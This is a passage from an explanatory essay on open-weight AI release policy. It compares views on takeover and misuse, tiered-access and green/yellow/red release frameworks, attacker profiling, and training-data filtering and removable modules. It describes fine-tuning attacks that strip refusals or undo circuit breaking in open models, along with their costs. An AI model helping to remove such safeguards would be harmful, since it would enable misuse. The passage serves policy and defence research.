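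"Neutral" also covers different attitudes. An organisation that never mentions open weights may be indifferent to them, or it may have decided, like Alexander, that a fight would waste influence. MIRI has no campaign against open models, yet if governments adopted its treaty, no developer could publish a new one near today's frontier. A ban on open models alone would also deny users such a model, but closed companies could still train one and rent out access, which MIRI's treaty would prevent.

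### What divides the camps

| | Open weights | Warning expected | Main fear | View of the politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander | Tolerate for now | Small disasters | Takeover | Early opposition would fail |
| Greenblatt | Tolerate up to a high threshold | Greater awareness from open models themselves | Takeover | A fight would cost allies |
| MIRI | Casualty of a wider halt | Possibly none | Takeover | Support could appear suddenly |
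| Mowshowitz | Unsafe at the frontier | Small disasters that people may ignore | Takeover, with misuse first | Critics attack even mild bills |
| Amodei | Test before release | Results of tests | Misuse and authoritarian states | Bans on use are pointless |

People who most fear an AI takeover are often the least worried about open weights themselves. If nobody can align a superintelligence, whether anyone builds it matters far more than whether its weights are public. People who mainly fear terrorists and criminals see a much bigger difference between open and closed models, because a company's safeguards may be the only obstacle to an attack.

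The political disagreement is partly about timing. Like Alexander, MIRI thinks an alarming crisis or near miss could suddenly make governments willing to act. But it draws the opposite conclusion about what to do beforehand, and has written a treaty so that one is ready. Alexander would save his influence for causes where waiting is fatal, which include MIRI's main cause, superintelligence. The two could work together on that while disagreeing about the next Chinese model release.

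Alexander wrote that the industry expected open models with dangerous hacking abilities within a year, but GLM-5.3 arrived the same month as his essay. He can point out that no catastrophe followed, but he never said how much damage would count as the foreshock, or which government would have to react to it. A U.S. ban would not bind Z.ai or Moonshot. Mowshowitz expects the Chinese government to keep encouraging open models for as long as it can and then to "come down hard", as it did during COVID. If he is right, Alexander's strategy depends at least as much on what alarms the Chinese government as on what alarms the American one.

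## Proposals for a release rule fixed in advance

Alexander would wait for a small disaster to turn the public against dangerous open models. Other supporters of conditional openness want developers and governments to agree beforehand on what would stop a release. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a policy institute in Brussels, outlined a way to do this. In November 2026, Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.3, and the consultancy Concordia AI published a more detailed procedure, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Both proposals mainly cover how to measure a model and what a developer should do at each level of danger. Neither has legal force or sets a score that a model must stay below.

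### Four levels of access

Özcan and colleagues call their approach tiered, because a developer would share a model more or less widely depending on the evidence that it is safe. They describe four levels of access:

- Anyone may download the weights. They expect this to suit most models, and they don't ask developers to withdraw the ones already published.
- Only vetted researchers may download the weights. This is for models that exceed a safety threshold but have clear scientific value.
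- Researchers may experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that never gives them the weights.
- The developer withholds the model.

The idea of vetted downloads comes from medicine, where UK Biobank gives health data only to approved researchers who meet its security standards. But a leak can turn a restricted release into an open one, as happened with the first LLaMA model.

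Özcan and colleagues recommend presenting the evidence as a safety case, a format that AISI uses. A safety case consists of a precise claim, the evidence for it, and an argument connecting the two. A developer might claim that no skilled team could turn its model into a useful adviser for a novice making a virus, and offer its own failed attempts as evidence. It would then have to argue that other teams would fail too, which is usually the hardest part.

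Government safety institutes such as AISI would lead the work on thresholds and tests, because formal standards bodies such as ISO move too slowly. Specialists in biology, chemistry and critical infrastructure would help them. Özcan and colleagues compare two reports on AI and biological weapons to show why. The US National Academies studied specialised tools for tasks such as designing proteins, while RAND studied general language models and sounded much more worried. Both thought that making a weapon still took considerable expertise, but a government could reasonably respond to the National Academies' report with monitoring and to RAND's with restrictions.

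Intelligence agencies might also give the institutes classified information about threats. That could improve the thresholds but would make them harder for outsiders to check, which was METR's complaint about OpenAI's criteria for gpt-oss.

Özcan and colleagues admit that some future models may be too dangerous for any level of openness, which would leave most of the world without access to them. They think withholding such models may be the safest course, especially if governments and experts in many countries agree on it. Critics who fear concentrated power would still object.

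### Why the line is lower for open weights

Concordia and Z.ai sort models into green, yellow, and red zones. A developer may publish a green model. If a model is yellow, the developer releases it in stages, gives access only to vetted users, or hosts it on its own servers while deciding whether to release the weights. If a model is red, the developer suspends the release until someone re-evaluates the model. The red lines come from a companion document by Concordia and Shanghai AI Lab. They cover hacking, biology, and large-scale persuasion, the last of which OpenAI no longer tracks.

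The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* judges a closed model as its users encounter it, with refusals and monitoring in place. It judges an open model by the most that an actor with money, computing power and expertise comparable to a developer's could get out of it through fine-tuning. Meeting this demanding standard for GLM-5.2 would have meant foreseeing much of what became GLM-5.3.

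Concordia and Z.ai conclude that an open model crosses the same danger threshold at a lower measured capability than a closed one. A simple formula shows why:

successful attacks = people who try × share who get past the company × chance that each succeeds

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people a year try to misuse a model. If the model is closed and the company stops 90% of them, 100 remain, and if each has a 1% chance of success, one attack succeeds. If the weights are public, all 1,000 remain, so each must have only a 0.1% chance for the result to be the same. An open model therefore has to be much less helpful to attackers to be equally safe. The difference shrinks if the closed model's safeguards work badly. If the company stops only half the attackers, the open model is equally safe at a 0.5% chance of success.

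The threshold also depends on society's defences. If companies that sell DNA start checking every order, a model that was too dangerous to release last year may become acceptable. Open models can also help people build defences. GLM-5.3's release suggested a threshold that moves in this way. But Concordia and Z.ai want developers to weigh capability, attackers, setting and defences in one overall judgement, with no separate test for each. OpenAI gave METR a similar answer when METR asked what would make gpt-oss too dangerous. In making such a judgement, a developer keen to publish could easily overestimate the defences.

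Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 shows how little the yellow zone might require. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* presents it as an example of staged release because security partners tested the model before the public got the weights. If a yellow model's weights come out a couple of weeks later, staged release only briefly delays attackers' access to the same model.

### Naming the attacker before the test

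Neither proposal specifies exactly how much money or time a tester should assume an attacker has. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University that appeared online in August 2026, offers a way to do this. It divides each of its six attributes into four or five levels, 29 in all. Money, for example, runs from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and time from less than a day to more than six months. The levels for money are based partly on real cases. The September 11 attacks cost about $900,000 in today's dollars, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its sarin programme.

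Two worked examples show why the details matter. In the first, a radicalised microbiology graduate works alone, with months to spare and hardly any money. The graduate already knows the science, so a test should measure how well the model helps with planning. In the second, a group of five criminals has up to $1 million and about a week, but knows little about the target and mostly needs information. The levels must be applied with some care, because the taxonomy rates the graduate as able to run their own models but describes them as having little experience beyond consumer apps.

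The project also surveyed the safety policies of twelve developers. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no attacker. The start-up Magic described an unusually precise one, a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. DeepSeek and MiniMax, which publish their weights, had said almost nothing publicly on the subject.

The taxonomy's proposed remedy is for developers to publish an attacker profile before testing, for an outside auditor to check that the tests match it, and for a public registry to record both. A developer could then no longer respond to a worrying result by deciding that the assumed attacker was unrealistic. The taxonomy leaves the acceptable level of risk for others to decide.

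### One model under both procedures

Suppose a developer has an open model called Rowan, and testers score how much it helps with biological weapons, out of 100. Rowan scores 20 as released because it refuses most questions. It scores 58 with its refusals removed, and 66 after a well-funded team fine-tunes it for a month.

The numbers in this example are invented, since the proposals give none. Suppose a safety institute using the tiered approach sets the threshold for open release at 70. Suppose also that under the framework, a closed model would need extra precautions starting at 70, but the developer subtracts 10 points because the weights will be public. Rowan's yellow zone then begins at 60, and its red zone at 80.

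If the institute accepted the safety case, it would let anyone download Rowan, because 66 is below 70. Under the framework, Rowan is yellow, so the developer would have to restrict or stage the release. The table shows what happens if the developer trains Rowan further before release, or if defences improve.

| Situation | Score after fine-tuning | Tiered approach | Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rowan as first tested | 66 | Anyone may download | Yellow: staged or restricted release |
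| After more training | 72 | Vetted researchers, if the scientific value is clear | Yellow: staged or restricted release |
| After more training, with better DNA screening that raises the framework's lines by 15 points | 72 | Vetted researchers, if the scientific value is clear | Green: anyone may download |
| After much more training | 84 | Vetted researchers, if the scientific value is clear | Red: no release for now |

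The framework is stricter at 66 because it includes a safety margin, though an institute could build the same margin into its own threshold. It is also stricter at 84, where the tiered approach still lets some researchers have the weights. With better DNA screening, the framework becomes the more permissive of the two because the institute in this example has not changed its threshold.

The result also depends on what the institute assumes about the attacker. If six months of fine-tuning would bring the original Rowan from 66 to 71, the institute would refuse an open release. It therefore needs to set the attacker's time and budget in advance, along with the threshold.

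Rowan could pass without a proper test, because the framework applies only to models near the frontier and recommends simplified evaluation for those well below it. Suppose the best closed model would score 95 without safeguards. Rowan's developer could decide that its model is well below the frontier, skip the fine-tuning, record a score of 20 and call the model green. To prevent this, developers would have to estimate the worst case before deciding how much testing a model needs.

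### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A developer whose model is above the threshold may be able to bring its next model below it by leaving dangerous subjects out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*, a study by AISI, EleutherAI and Oxford, and found filtering more than ten times as effective as defences added later.

The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. To filter the training data, a program first searched every document for words linked to dangerous biology. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two such words and passed immediately. In the two-step filter, a small language model trained on almost 200,000 labelled examples then reviewed the rest and kept those it judged harmless. The strictest version instead removed every flagged document,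 which was 8–9% of the total. The two-step filter used less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

The researchers then asked the models about biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. They had to repair the standard multiple-choice test first, because a model could score 46% by always choosing the longest of the four answers. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the others. They did about as well as an unfiltered model on general knowledge and common sense.

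The researchers then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps. The models still had much less of this knowledge than an unfiltered one, whereas earlier defences had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking, an alternative method that scrambles a trained model's processing of dangerous topics, but it did not undo the filtering.

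However, this attack took only about 17 hours on two chips and used roughly 1/1,800 as much text as the original training. O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone able to run 100 steps could easily run thousands more. They think good data would be harder to get, since the research dataset and its tests had cost other researchers over $200,000 to make. That cost might stop a lone amateur, but OpenAI assumed an attacker with at least a million dollars when it tested gpt-oss.

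Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but combining the passage with fine-tuning defeated every defence the researchers tried. The weakness may matter less than it seems, because a person who can find the right passage could also read it without the model.

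The largest uncertainty is scale. GLM-5.3 has about 46 times as many parameters as these models, which were not trained to hold a conversation. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* raises the possibility that capable models could infer dangerous facts from harmless documents. It also points out that filters can fail, as OpenAI's apparently did with gpt-oss, and that a developer may discover the failure only after a long training run and have to start again.

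### Removable modules

With filtering, a company that wants to publish a safe model and also sell a full version to vetted laboratories has to train two models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose a way to get both from one training run. Most of them work at AE Studio and two work at Anthropic. Amodei's July post mentioned the two companies' research.

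Their method adds a small module to each layer of the network for every sensitive subject. When the model trains on a virology text, the text passes through both the main network and the virology modules. Training always adjusts the modules, but in their main experiment it adjusted the main network only about half the time. Knowledge of virology therefore collects mostly in the modules, which the developer can remove before publishing the weights. Switching the modules back on restores the ability, so the developer has to delete them completely, and anyone who stole them could undo the precaution.

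The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Roland and colleagues measured knowledge of a subject with a "compute ratio":

compute ratio = training an ordinary model needs to predict the subject's text equally well ÷ the ordinary model's full training

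A ratio of 1 means the model predicts the text as well as a fully trained ordinary model. A ratio of 0.6 means it does as well as the ordinary model did after 60% of its training.

With accurate labels on all the training text, the modular model performed about as well as separately filtered models, on both the subjects it kept and those removed. Training it took a fifth of the compute needed to train five filtered models. When only half the text had labels, it did better than filtering, with a ratio of 0.60 on the removed subjects compared with 0.85 for filtering. This could be an advantage, because nobody can label the whole web accurately.

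But a ratio of 0.60 is far from complete ignorance. Some of the remaining ability is general skill with language, which a developer would want to keep. The researchers measured how well the models predict text, not whether they could help with a dangerous task, so the ratio can't show whether a model is below a capability threshold.

Roland and colleagues also trained models ranging from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Removal became more effective as the models grew, but the researchers trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes. Their fine-tuning attack used about half a million tokens, roughly 1/600 of the amount used in *Deep Ignorance*. They don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

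Other developers, including Thinking Machines Lab, also want to separate dangerous abilities from general intelligence. If this works, the best open models could stay close to the frontier in most subjects and lack only the dangerous abilities. That would address more of the concern about concentrated power than a threshold that holds back the whole model.

Removing dangerous knowledge from a model will probably be easier in biology than in hacking. Most people never need detailed virology from a model, but finding a software flaw takes much the same skill whether the aim is to fix it or exploit it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists separating offensive from defensive hacking as an unsolved problem. In the modular experiment, the cybersecurity module learned from research papers, while ordinary programming code went into the main network, so deleting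 the module might leave much of what a hacker needs. Open models have also come closer to a dangerous threshold in hacking than in any other area.

### Developers in other countries

One objection to any release rule is that it binds only the developers who accept it or fall under its jurisdiction, as the release of GLM-5.3 showed.

Özcan and colleagues reply that national safety institutes should agree on common tests, since people can download a model anywhere. They admit that this will be difficult. The institutes have different priorities. Singapore's, for example, is more interested in particular applications than in the most advanced models. The United States and Britain didn't sign the declaration from the 2025 AI summit in Paris, and the declaration itself endorsed open-source AI without dealing with the most advanced models separately.

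The Concordia and Z.ai framework is a partial answer, because Z.ai, a leading Chinese developer, helped write it. A Chinese national standards committee has also recommended that developers and open-source communities agree on prohibited uses and on how to disclose risks. However, no other developer helped write the framework, and Z.ai can ignore its recommendations without penalty.

Hosting sites could enforce some of the rules across borders. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* suggests that these sites check who downloads a model and monitor how people use it. If Hugging Face refused to host a dangerous Chinese model, fewer people would find it. But the developer could post it on another site, such as ModelScope, and restrictions on the original often disappear when someone uploads a modified copy.

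Developers could more realistically agree on a release rule for the largest models than for ordinary software. Few companies can afford to train a leading model, so a rule covering perhaps a dozen of them would reach most of the models that matter. The rule would still fail if one company refused, and that company would gain the customers who wanted the strongest open model.

### Dangers that appear after release

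Developers also have to decide using tests that may miss something, and people keep finding better ways to fine-tune models and connect them to other tools. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Anthropic warned in February 2026 that clearly ruling out that a model had reached the next dangerous level might soon be "difficult or impossible". The warning concerned Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model that Anthropic could still monitor and withdraw.

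Concordia and Z.ai's main reply is the safety margin, which gives defenders time but eventually runs out. If better fine-tuning adds four points a year to the score an attacker can get from Rowan, that score will rise from 66 to 70 in one year. Had the developer published only models that scored below 60, attackers would have needed at least two and a half years to reach 70.

Concordia and Z.ai also want developers to test again after any important change in a model's training, design, tools or method of release. After release, they suggest watching for abuse of similar closed models and for dangerous modified copies on hosting sites. If a published model turns out to be red, they accept that only outside defences can help. Özcan and colleagues propose preparing those defences early, with national teams that collect reports of AI misuse and rehearse their response to an attack.

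These replies describe ways to limit the damage from a mistake, but not ways to prevent one. Supporters of the procedures therefore have to argue that a few such mistakes would be tolerable. That is plausible for a model slightly above the threshold, but much less so for one that could help someone start a pandemic.

### Who can afford the tests

Good testing is expensive, and following the taxonomy of attackers would make it more so. The taxonomy recommends that testers spend about as much as a real attacker would, and cites AISI's finding that models succeed at more hacking tasks when given more computing power. If a serious attempt to make a model dangerous costs $1 million, it adds 1% to the cost of a $100 million training run and 20% to the cost of a $5 million one. A small company may then decide not to publish even a harmless model.

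Concordia and Z.ai would apply the full procedure only near the frontier, which would spare small developers but might also let a model like Rowan avoid a proper test. Özcan and colleagues want public institutes to develop the tests, and public and philanthropic funders to support research on safeguards. Each company would then not have to invent its own methods, but someone would still have to pay to run the tests. A government that requires the tests could pay for them for companies below a certain size, which would meet the objection more directly than either proposal.

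Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that running a vetted-access scheme also costs money, but say that developers who believe in openness should be prepared to pay for it. They also suggest that these developers help people use existing open models instead of releasing ever more powerful ones. A start-up that followed this suggestion would in effect have to stop competing with OpenAI or Anthropic.
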